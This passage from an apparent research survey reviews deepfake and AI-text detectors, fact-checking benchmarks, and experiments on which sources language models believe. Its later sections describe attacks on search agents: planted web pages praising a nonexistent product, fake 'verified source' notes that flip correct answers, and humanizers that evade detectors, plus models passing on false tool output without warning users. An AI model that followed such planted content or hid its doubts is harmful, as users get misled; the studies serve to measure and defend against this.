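*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from the detection company Neural Defend, summarises several tests that other researchers ran on voice detectors. On the recordings in Deepfake-Eval-2024, open detectors lost about 48% of their AUROC, while the best commercial service reached 93%.

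Academic detectors did much worse in two newer tests. In one, eleven detectors had equal error rates between 40% and 50% on social media recordings in 14 languages; random guessing would give 50%. In the other, researchers played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, which a scammer could do with two phones. Detectors that weren't specially trained for re-recorded speech had equal error rates between 38% and 56%.

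Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, tested a very simple voice detector on short clips. They took a general speech model that had not been trained to detect fakes, left it unchanged, and used recordings from 2019 to train a linear classifier on its output. The classifier compares a weighted sum of that output with a threshold.

The classifier detected an average of 89% of fakes from 84 speech generators, using clips that the team cut or padded to four seconds. The rate ranged from 39% for Deepgram to 100% for several others. Four seconds are enough to detect many synthetic voices, but the team didn't test whether longer clips would help with the difficult ones. This collection contained no real speech, so the team couldn't use it to measure the false positive rate. On the 2019 benchmark, which includes real speech, the equal error rate was 4.8%.

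### How well people spot fakes

An agent could also leave doubtful cases to its user, but Shykula and colleagues cite a review of 56 studies in which people were close to chance at recognising AI-generated videos. The table shows results from their own study and from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of voices. The last column is the share of fakes that people recognised minus the share of real items they wrongly called fake. Guessing would give 0.

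| Test | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ videos | 74.5% | 75.5% | 50 points |
| DF26 videos | 52.6% | 76.0% | 29 points |
| Voices in 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 46 points |
| Voices in 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 35 points |

About 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, took part in the video study. They called only 24% of real clips fake, so a clip they called fake was still more likely to be one. Shykula and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they describe the 52.6% as near chance. But participants could not tell real clips from those that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame, 25% of which they called fake.

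People and detectors had trouble with different clips. On the LTX clips, the best of the nine detectors reached an AUROC of 84%. On Grok Imagine clips, eight of the nine did worse than guessing, while people recognised 77% of the fakes. An agent shouldn't dismiss a user's suspicion just because its detector has found nothing.

The 2026 voice study was much larger, with 1,768 participants and 138 speech generators. It concludes that people have become more sceptical of all recordings, not worse at hearing artefacts. But greater suspicion alone should have led them to recognise a larger share of the fakes, and that share fell slightly, so the newer fakes probably also sound more natural. An automatic detector was 94.5% accurate on the 2026 recordings, but less than 85% accurate on those from two families of recent generators.

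### Text: untouched, polished and disguised

The best text detectors now rarely mistake ordinary English prose by people for AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general language models, which were given a simple prompt and no tools, on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022.

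An agent that runs on a leading model may therefore not need a separate text detector. Leading models have only recently become this accurate. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

The false positive rates apply less well to newer and non-English text. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of that calculation because some might be machine translations. The language models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Some of these flags may be correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

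Text that a person wrote and an AI polished is harder to classify. The leading models labelled 77% to 81% of such texts as AI prose. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the benchmark counts any AI editing, even where it changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram's definition requires more.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured what happens to edited text. They took 642 abstracts of academic papers and had Gemini 3 Flash either polish each abstract or write a new one from the article. They then ran the AI versions through a *humanizer*, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. The table shows how much each detector flagged:

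| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–2025 abstracts after AI polishing | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New AI abstracts of 2023–2025 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All AI versions from 2023–2025 after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Some of the recent originals were probably written with AI, so the second row doesn't give false positive rates. The polishing prompt also allowed more than grammar corrections. Still, an agent that treated AI text as a warning sign would flag many honest shopkeepers who had a chatbot improve their product descriptions, and would miss a scammer who used a humanizer. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, but a scammer may not care much whether the meaning changes.

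The documents in the large comparison averaged 751 words, but detectors can also work on much shorter texts. The detector in *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) separated human from AI text almost perfectly even in single sentences, though only when it had trained on the same kind of text from the same language models.

### Tomorrow's generator

A benchmark can include only generators that already exist. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4, Ren and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged only 34% of abstracts written by the new model, although it was almost perfect on older models. Pangram did better after an update. Rewriting AI text specifically to evade Pangram also worked well and didn't require a new model.

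Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained an earlier detection method on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The method estimated that language models had written 15% of the sentences. Training on newer human text could correct this error, but text that certainly contains no AI writing is increasingly hard to find.

One proposed solution is a detector that keeps learning from the unlabelled texts users submit, since texts from the same new model resemble each other. This method needs many texts, so it could work for a service that checks thousands a day but not for a personal agent with one suspicious message.

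Miyachi and Uys measured how much regular updates help with images and video. They tested three versions of BitMind's detector on fakes from generators that the oldest version had not been trained on. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUROC rose from 84% to 90% for images and from 86% to 94% for videos. The newer versions had been trained on these families of generators, so the test measures how quickly BitMind caught up with them, not how well its detector will do on new families.

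They also ran the April version on fakes made more than two months after it was finished. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos at its default threshold. These fakes came from the same competition that supplies BitMind's training data, so fakes from an unfamiliar generator could be harder to detect.

A detector with a high average score over many generators can still do badly on a new one. Pagon and colleagues found that their simple classifier did best on generators whose output resembled the fakes in its training data more than it resembled real recordings. On a benchmark with 31 video generators, the classifier's average AUROC was 88.5%, within about 1.3 points of the best specialised detector, but its scores for individual generators ranged from 63% to 100%. If most generators in a benchmark resemble older ones, the average will be high even if the detector fails on new kinds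 of generators.

Before an agent relies on a detector's "no fake found", it should therefore check when the detector was last updated.

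## Benchmark tests of automated fact-checking

To judge whether a caption or a sale price is true, an agent has to look for evidence outside the file, as human fact-checkers do. Automated fact-checking systems take a claim, search for evidence and give a verdict. On claims from early 2026, the best models with web search were right about 90% of the time. Systems do much worse when the correct verdict is that the evidence is missing or conflicting.

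### One claim, step by step

In November 2020, the American politician Morgan Griffith claimed that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, use this claim as an example. A fact-checking system would handle it in roughly four steps:

1. **Pick out a checkable claim.** Emissions are measurable, so evidence can settle the matter. An opinion about climate policy would drop out here. The system also notes the date, since "previous years" means little without it.
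2. **Search for evidence.** The system turns the claim into questions and looks for answers. US emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017. In 2018, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4%.
3. **Judge the evidence.** The fall of 12% between 2007 and 2017 supports the claim, and the later rise counts against it.
4. **Give a verdict.** The options are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The human annotators chose the last one.

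The verdict is debatable, because even if all greenhouse emissions had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would still have been 9% below the 2007 level. "Supported" is therefore a reasonable answer too, but a system that gave it would get no credit.

The wording of a search greatly affects how much evidence it finds. In a small test with 20 claims, searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, searching with questions generated by a model found it for 9, and searching with questions written by people found it for 16.

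### How the benchmarks work

FEVER (2018) contains claims that people wrote for the benchmark, and systems check them against Wikipedia. AVeriTeC (2023) is closer to an agent's task. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), it has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators recorded the evidence for each claim as questions and answers, using only web pages available before the claim was made.

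AVeriTeC counts a verdict only if the system also found good enough evidence. In the 2025 version, a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports more than half of them. If the emissions evidence consisted of three facts, a system that found two of them would pass, but one that found only the rise in 2018 would score nothing, even with the right verdict. Without this rule, a program could get 72% of the 2025 test claims right by calling every claim "refuted".

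The rule can also penalise good evidence that differs from the annotators'. People rated 79% of a sample of the systems' evidence as mostly or very relevant, but 41% of the sample covered little or none of the annotators' evidence.

### Contest results from 2024 to 2026

Researchers compete on these benchmarks in yearly contests called shared tasks:

| Year | Claims | Winner | Score | Permitted models |
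|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text | TUDA_MAI | 63% | Any |
| 2025 | Text | CTU AIC | 33% | Open models on one graphics processor, at most a minute per claim on average |
| 2026 | Text with images | HUMANE | 55% | Any |

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2024 result. The runner-up, described in *HerO at AVeriTeC* (2024), scored 57% using only open models.

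The lower score in 2025 doesn't mean systems got worse. Besides restricting the models, the organisers replaced the old evidence score, which counted matching words and had almost no correlation with human ratings. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists both scores for the same systems. The winner had 41% under the old method and 33% under the new one, while the EFC team fell from 49% to 20%. The 2026 contest again used different claims, and it lowered the evidence threshold to 30% (Cao, Deng and colleagues, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

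Nearly every system failed on claims where the evidence was missing or conflicting. In 2025, none scored above 10% on either kind of claim. The 2026 winner scored 0% where evidence was missing and 29% where it conflicted, though the test set had only about 21 claims of the first kind and 7 of the second. A personal agent will face missing evidence far more often than in these tests, for example whenever it checks a shop that nobody has written about.

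### Finding evidence and using it

A fact-checking system can reach a wrong verdict because it searched badly or because it misread good evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by tracing the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on a small open model.

The system first searched small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a clear verdict, although it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave this answer. In the other 18, automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overruled it.

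One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and concluded that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

When the system had to search about twenty million Wikipedia passages, or the full collection of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan further searches didn't recover the loss, though a stronger model might use them better. *DeepFact* (2026) also found little benefit from simply searching more. When an existing research agent searched more deeply, its cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28 and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. A new agent designed to check the details of each claim reached 83.4%.

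### Leading models on new claims

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, many with images or videos. Half the claims were true and not misleading, and half were false or misleading. The models could search the web, but not pages published after the claim, so they couldn't find the answer in a later fact-check.

Each model rated claims from −1 (false) to +1 (true), with 0 for "unsure". The error is the average squared difference from the correct rating. Calling a fully true claim completely false therefore costs 4, while answering "unsure" costs 1. Each cell shows the result without search, then with search:

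| Model | Accuracy | Error on true claims | Error on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% → 90% | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.34 → 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% → 91% | 1.10 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% → 83% | 1.21 → 0.64 | 0.05 → 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% → 77% | 1.18 → 0.54 | 0.24 → 0.17 |

With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall error, 0.18, which is equivalent to completely reversing one rating in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 acceptable. None of the four models tested reached that level, though newer models have since replaced them all. Claude's error rose to 0.28 when it ran inside DEFAME, a system built for fact-checking.

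### True news that models reject

Without search, three of the four models would have done better on true claims by always answering "unsure". Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 1.21 on true claims is what a model would get by rating 30% of them completely false and the rest perfectly. Its error on false claims is equivalent to rating only about 1% of them completely true and the rest perfectly. An agent that relied on this model's memory would catch most falsehoods but reject a lot of real news.

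Part of this bias may come from how the test was made. Fact-checkers rarely publish articles about true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues created some by having language models correct false claims, and kept the original pictures. A picture from a well-known rumour may look suspicious even with a correct caption. But a model's training cutoff also matters. In a separate test on claims from 2020 to 2026, again without search, the models' average error rose from about 0.6 for claims before the cutoff to over 0.8 for later ones.

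In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), researchers showed four models 975 news passages, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. An agent that discarded everything the models flagged would lose at least a third of the genuine news. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one in 94% of cases, but an agent on the web doesn't have that information.

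Neither study separates news that contradicts the training data, such as the appointment of a new president, from news that is merely unfamiliar. The agent should search before it rejects either kind. The instructions for a checker in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) include the rule that not knowing a claim doesn't prove it false. But they allow only two verdicts, and the checker must treat a claim as false if a search can't confirm it. It would therefore label the first true report of an event false until another outlet confirmed it.

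*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) tested whether models recognise when it is too early to judge a claim. The models assessed 4,392 claims about events in November 2025, using evidence available three days before each event, on the day, or three days after. The earliest evidence was insufficient for 84% of the claims. At that stage, GPT-5.2 gave the appropriate answer 81% of the time, compared with 24% for Llama 3.3 70B, which often gave firm verdicts. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, so GPT-5.2's result shows caution more than skill. With evidence from after the event, GPT-5.2 was right 77% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, was right 82% of the time.

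These results may still overstate how well models check breaking news. Another language model wrote the claims in *LiveFact*, although people checked them. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some newly published claims in such benchmarks concern old facts, such as established policies, which a model can verify from memory.

### Comparisons with human fact-checkers

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* compared 15 models' verdicts on about 6,000 claims with those of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact uses six grades, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, standard models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six grades. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50.

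GPT-4o achieved the best result, 0.90, with access to summaries of PolitiFact's articles. These summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the system nearly always found the summary for the claim in question. The test therefore shows that models can look up an existing verdict, not that they can check a new claim. Looking up verdicts is still useful because false claims often reappear. Schlichtkrull recommends that agents consult databases of earlier fact-checks, even though researchers regard this as cheating in benchmarks.

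A model can reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific claims, compared 158 GPT-5 explanations with human fact-checkers' reasoning. Only 19% followed the same reasoning, 75% used different reasoning based on evidence, and 6% had no basis in the evidence.

On the social network X, users write corrections called Community Notes, and X displays those that raters with different views find helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had an AI system write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes, and this advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme.

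Raters could also mark what was wrong with a note. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24% and 23% of critical ratings), but called AI notes unnecessary more often (37% compared with 26%). The AI system often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. It also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, since it had no tools for detecting such content. The ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, so they are only indirect evidence of accuracy.

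### Late fact-checks, planted evidence and cost

An agent often needs an answer before any human has checked the claim. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that X users had asked the chatbot Grok about. No one had written a Community Note for 84% of them. When X displayed a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok usually answered within about a minute. X never displays notes that confirm a post as true, although users had written 2,981 such notes for these posts. If a post has no visible note, an agent therefore can't conclude that the post is true or that nobody has checked it.

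The evidence may also be false. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that FEVER and AVeriTeC assume clean and complete evidence. AVeriTeC's organisers add distracting pages, which they find by changing names, dates and events in the search queries, but nobody wrote these pages to deceive the system. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle the sweater boutique and its magazine.

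Checking everything would be slow and expensive. The systems in the 2025 contest took between 7 and 54 seconds per claim, so the slowest would need 18 minutes to check 20 claims on a product page one after another. At the research agent's lower price of $0.18 per claim, those 20 checks would cost $3.60, a noticeable addition to the price of a $59.99 sweater. Schlichtkrull therefore suggests first assessing how much is at stake and how certain the agent already is. For the sweater, that would mean checking whether the shop delivers before where the wool comes from.

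## Experiments on which sources language models believe

The pages an agent finds often disagree. One may list a sweater as wool and another as acrylic, and the agent's model has to settle on an answer. To measure how much the source affects that answer, researchers show a model the same conflicting statements several times, changing only the sources named. Models respond strongly to labels such as "government" or "verified", but hardly at all to how reliable a real news site is.

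### One fact, two invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about people, buildings and products that don't exist, so no model could have learned the answer in training. Each pair is two tables that differ in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model has to choose between the two values.

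The researchers first show the tables without sources and record the probability that the model gives to answer A. They then name a source for each table and record it again. The source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user. The source preference is then 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the 55% controls for anything else that makes the model choose A. The researchers also run every test with the tables in the opposite order, because position affects the answer.

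Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one with no source. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

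Because the sources are invented, the reputation of real outlets can't influence the result. But an invented registry has no record of accuracy, so the test can't show whether preferring it is a mistake. The models couldn't reason step by step, write a free answer or look for more evidence. The two statements were also always equally plausible. A forced choice excludes the best answer, that nobody can tell. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. With sources named, its average probability ranged from 0.2% for two OLMo models to 56% for Qwen2.5 14B.

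### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert then set one government table against two social media accounts that agreed with each other, or against one account that repeated itself:

| Social media evidence | Average change in source preference | Answer the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points | Social media |
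| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

The models gave a lot of weight to the extra copy and little to the extra source, which is almost the opposite of what a truth discovery method with copy detection would do. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities for a prompt with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. They also told it to consider the credibility of sources. When a government table competed with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. It had trained only on newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.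 However, the researchers trained only this one small model, and all the repetitions were exact copies, which a simple program could delete and scammers can easily avoid by rewording their fake reviews.

The effect of repetition varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared models' truth ratings of statements they had seen repeatedly in a simulated social network with their ratings of new ones. Gemma-3-4B rated the repeated statements as more true, while GPT-5-nano rated them as slightly less true.

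### Reliable and unreliable news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, including commercial ones. In each trial, the model first answered a question with a known numerical answer. The researchers then told it that a certain real news site gave a particular number, and asked again. That number was either the true value or a third, half, two or three times the true value. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, and the team took the reliability scores from combined expert ratings.

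The team defines two main measures:

- *Source discernment* is the correlation between the size of the model's change and the site's reliability.
- *Truth discernment* is the correlation between the size of the change and how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first answer.

Suppose the true answer is 30 and the model's first answer is 50, an error of 20. A claim of 15 has an error of 15, so its improvement is 5. A claim of 60 has an error of 30, so its improvement is −10. A model with good truth discernment would change its answer more in response to the claim of 15 than to the claim of 60.

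Both measures use rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Source discernment | Larger change for the more reliable site | Truth discernment | Correct first answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |
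| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 51% | 0.16 | 56% |

Source discernment could be low partly because the questions use different units. A change of one million people is larger than a change of one percentage point, whatever the source. But the third column compares only trials with the same question and claim, and all 13 models were within two points of chance there too.

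The size of the change correlated only weakly with popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with reliability (0.03).

Larger and newer models were better at moving towards the truth, but no better at weighing sources. One likely reason is that a model with more knowledge can more easily recognise an implausible number, whereas weighing a site requires knowledge of that site. Recognising implausible numbers is least helpful on topics the agent knows little about, which is when it most needs to search. The models also handled outside claims best on the question sets where their first answers were most accurate.

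These results are compatible with the clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, which had models compare different types of source when they had no prior knowledge of the answers. Here, every source was a news site, and the models compared its claim with their own first answer. Models probably respond to the obvious difference between a government registry and a stranger, but not to the smaller differences between news sites.

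### Stated ratings and actual choices

Developers can ask a model which sources it considers credible, but its answers often differ from the preferences it shows in practice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert compared such answers with models' choices between conflicting tables in 195 cases, one for each model and pair of source types. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38 cases, the two preferences were opposite. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible but favoured facts from younger people.

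Ashkinaze and colleagues separated two causes of low source discernment by asking models to rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert ratings, so they were partly accurate. The amount by which the models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the experts'. The models therefore misjudged some sites and also only partly used their own ratings when they changed their answers. The 0.46 may overstate that use, because a model that finds a claim plausible may rate the site that made it more favourably.

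Models can also accept a claim after correctly judging it to be wrong. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) had models check proposed answers in one trial and use them in another. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when checking. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent whose model can identify a false claim will act on that judgment.

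### How far an ideal reader would move

Kawada and Kellis also calculate how a rational reader should combine a source's answer with what the reader already believes. If the source is right with probability A and its mistakes are spread evenly over n wrong answers, the reader should multiply the odds that its answer is correct by nA/(1 − A). Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava derive their vote weights from the same factor.

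For models, they fit a slightly different rule:

final odds = (initial odds)^w × weight of the evidence

An ideal reader has w = 1. Nine models working on arithmetic problems had w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave too little weight to their own initial beliefs.

Suppose a model is working out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a tool returns 137. The model initially considers 127 a hundred times as likely as 137. The tool is right 90% of the time and has ten equally likely wrong answers, so its result multiplies the odds of 137 by 90. An ideal reader ends up with odds of 100 to 90 in favour of 127. With w = 0.4, the initial odds shrink from 100 to 100^0.4, or about 6.3, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 93%.

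### The word "verified"

A site's reliability barely affected the models in the news experiment, but a claim of authority can affect them a lot. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". The models answered in their own words. Among questions they had previously answered correctly, the note changed 45% of GPT-5.4's answers and 88% of Grok-4.20's to the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that rarely switched, doing so on 0.6% of questions.

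Of the wordings tested on the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the weakest effect and "verified" the strongest. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) similarly found that an endorsement had more effect the more expert the endorser was, including on models that reason before they answer. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong medical answer, one of these reasoning models also became more confident in its error.

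A user who claimed to be an expert influenced some models much less than the note from a verified source did. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. Training that stops a model from flattering its user may therefore do little to protect it from false claims stated confidently on a web page.

An agent can sensibly follow such a note if its own software wrote it after a check, but anyone can put the word "verified" on a page. Kumar and Chopra reduced the effect in four open models by suppressing a pattern of internal activity linked to endorsements. In Qwen3.5, the share of wrong answers after the note fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. They didn't test whether the altered model still accepted correct information from sources, which an agent would need to do.

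### Conflicts between text, numbers and tools

Written and numerical sources can also disagree. A review might praise a shop's fast deliveries while its delivery records show growing delays. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models with a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite forecasts, only one of which was correct. Qwen3 models tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text. Whichever evidence came last in the prompt usually had more influence, so the order of search results could affect an agent's answer.

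The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than the evidence marked as reliable. However, the reliability test is somewhat unfair, because the researchers made numbers "unreliable" by deleting half of them, and the remaining half can still show a clear trend.

The models did worst when a forecasting tool contradicted the observations. The prompt explained that the tool had used those same observations, so its forecast contained no new data. Even so, the accuracy of the Qwen3 and Gemma models was often near zero when the observations came before the forecast.

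*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that changed the results tools returned to agents. Six models adopted 40% of the wrong numbers when a calculation program returned them, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output. The two situations also differed in other ways, such as whether the agent could use tools, so whether the output came from a tool or the user may not explain the whole gap. For web searches, the two rates were almost the same (75% and 77%).

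Yang and colleagues also labelled false search results with a source and told the models to consider the labels. The average adoption rate was 72.4% with the label "Wikipedia" and 72.0% with "Reddit". A low-reliability label reduced the rate only to 70.3%, from 75.4% with no label. A model with no other evidence may have good reason to use a weak source, but it should then tell the user about its doubts. Across searches and calculations by all 14 models in the main test, only 4.2% of the answers that passed on false content included a warning.

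### Which shop or newspaper gets chosen

The same kind of preference affects what an agent recommends. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. Every model preferred some sites to others. All 12 favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target.

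The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, counting only the cases in which the agent selected just one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the agent selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, the median was 2%. Items from preferred sites may have had advantages that the list of requirements didn't capture, so the researchers also swapped the site names and addresses of matched items and left the descriptions unchanged. Showing a preferred shop's name raised a product's selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model.

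This preference isn't always bad for the user. A well-known shop is more likely to deliver than an unknown one, and the test took its requirements from the user's request, in which users rarely mention fraud. But the models rely on a famous name, which a scammer can copy and an honest boutique doesn't have.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a related weakness in how models respond to source names. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when shown its full name, but in only 53% when shown its X account name. The researchers also gave models three articles about each of 3,855 news events, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected.

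Telling these models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes made the imbalance worse. Instructions about what to look for worked better. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to focus on price, it chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Song and colleagues tested products whose price was missing. Telling models that a shop's address does not indicate its prices hardly changed their choices, but when both products were given the same price, models chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. An agent that looks up missing facts may rely less on a shop's name.

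Training can create such a preference where none existed. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop offered the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good.

### Older, newer and stronger models

*Whose Facts Win?* and the study of text and numbers both tested only open models, most of them small. Khan and colleagues also used mostly small models, the newest from 2025. The newest model in *Information Discernment* is GPT-5. The exact percentages in these four studies are therefore a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

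Tests of newer models don't show steady improvement. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted about half of the plausible false answers, including 33% to 40% of those on questions they had answered correctly without a search. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences for particular sites. *When the Tool Decides* (2026), a study of open models that used a specialised prediction program, found that stronger models copied the program's output more completely and ignored better alternatives of their own.

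Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the "verified" note, which shows that a capable model doesn't have to defer in this way, although the researchers could interpret only 77% of its answers. None of these experiments tested whether it would resist a whole page of false evidence equally well.

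## Experiments that put misleading pages before search agents

A search agent writes its own queries, reads several pages and can ignore anything it distrusts, whereas the model in the source-label experiments had to choose between statements that researchers put into its prompt. Even so, when researchers plant misleading pages among the search results, some models repeat the false content in most cases, while others almost never do. False evidence is usually more effective than hidden instructions, and several pages that agree are more effective than one.

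### How the experiments work

Suppose a user asks which password manager is best for a family. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The agent sends a query, and the researchers' program fetches real search results.
2. The program adds a planted page to the results or replaces some of them with planted pages. Here, the pages praise a password manager that doesn't exist.
3. The agent reads the results, may search again, and writes its answer.
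4. A language model judges whether the answer recommends the invented product.
5. The researchers run the same request with clean results.

The planted pages always appear in the results, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would find such a page on its own.

### SafeSearch: one bad page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first examined ordinary search results. GPT-4.1 wrote a plausible query for each of 1,000 invented users, and the researchers collected up to ten Google results per query. The model classified 4.3% of the 8,933 results as probable content farms, which are sites that mass-produce shallow articles to attract search traffic. If such pages were spread randomly across searches, about 36% of searches with ten results would include at least one. This figure is rough because it depends on the model's classifications.

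They also asked the small model Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, with and without search. Search changed 46 answers. Most of these changes made the model more accepting of risky treatments, often after it had read anecdotal blogs.

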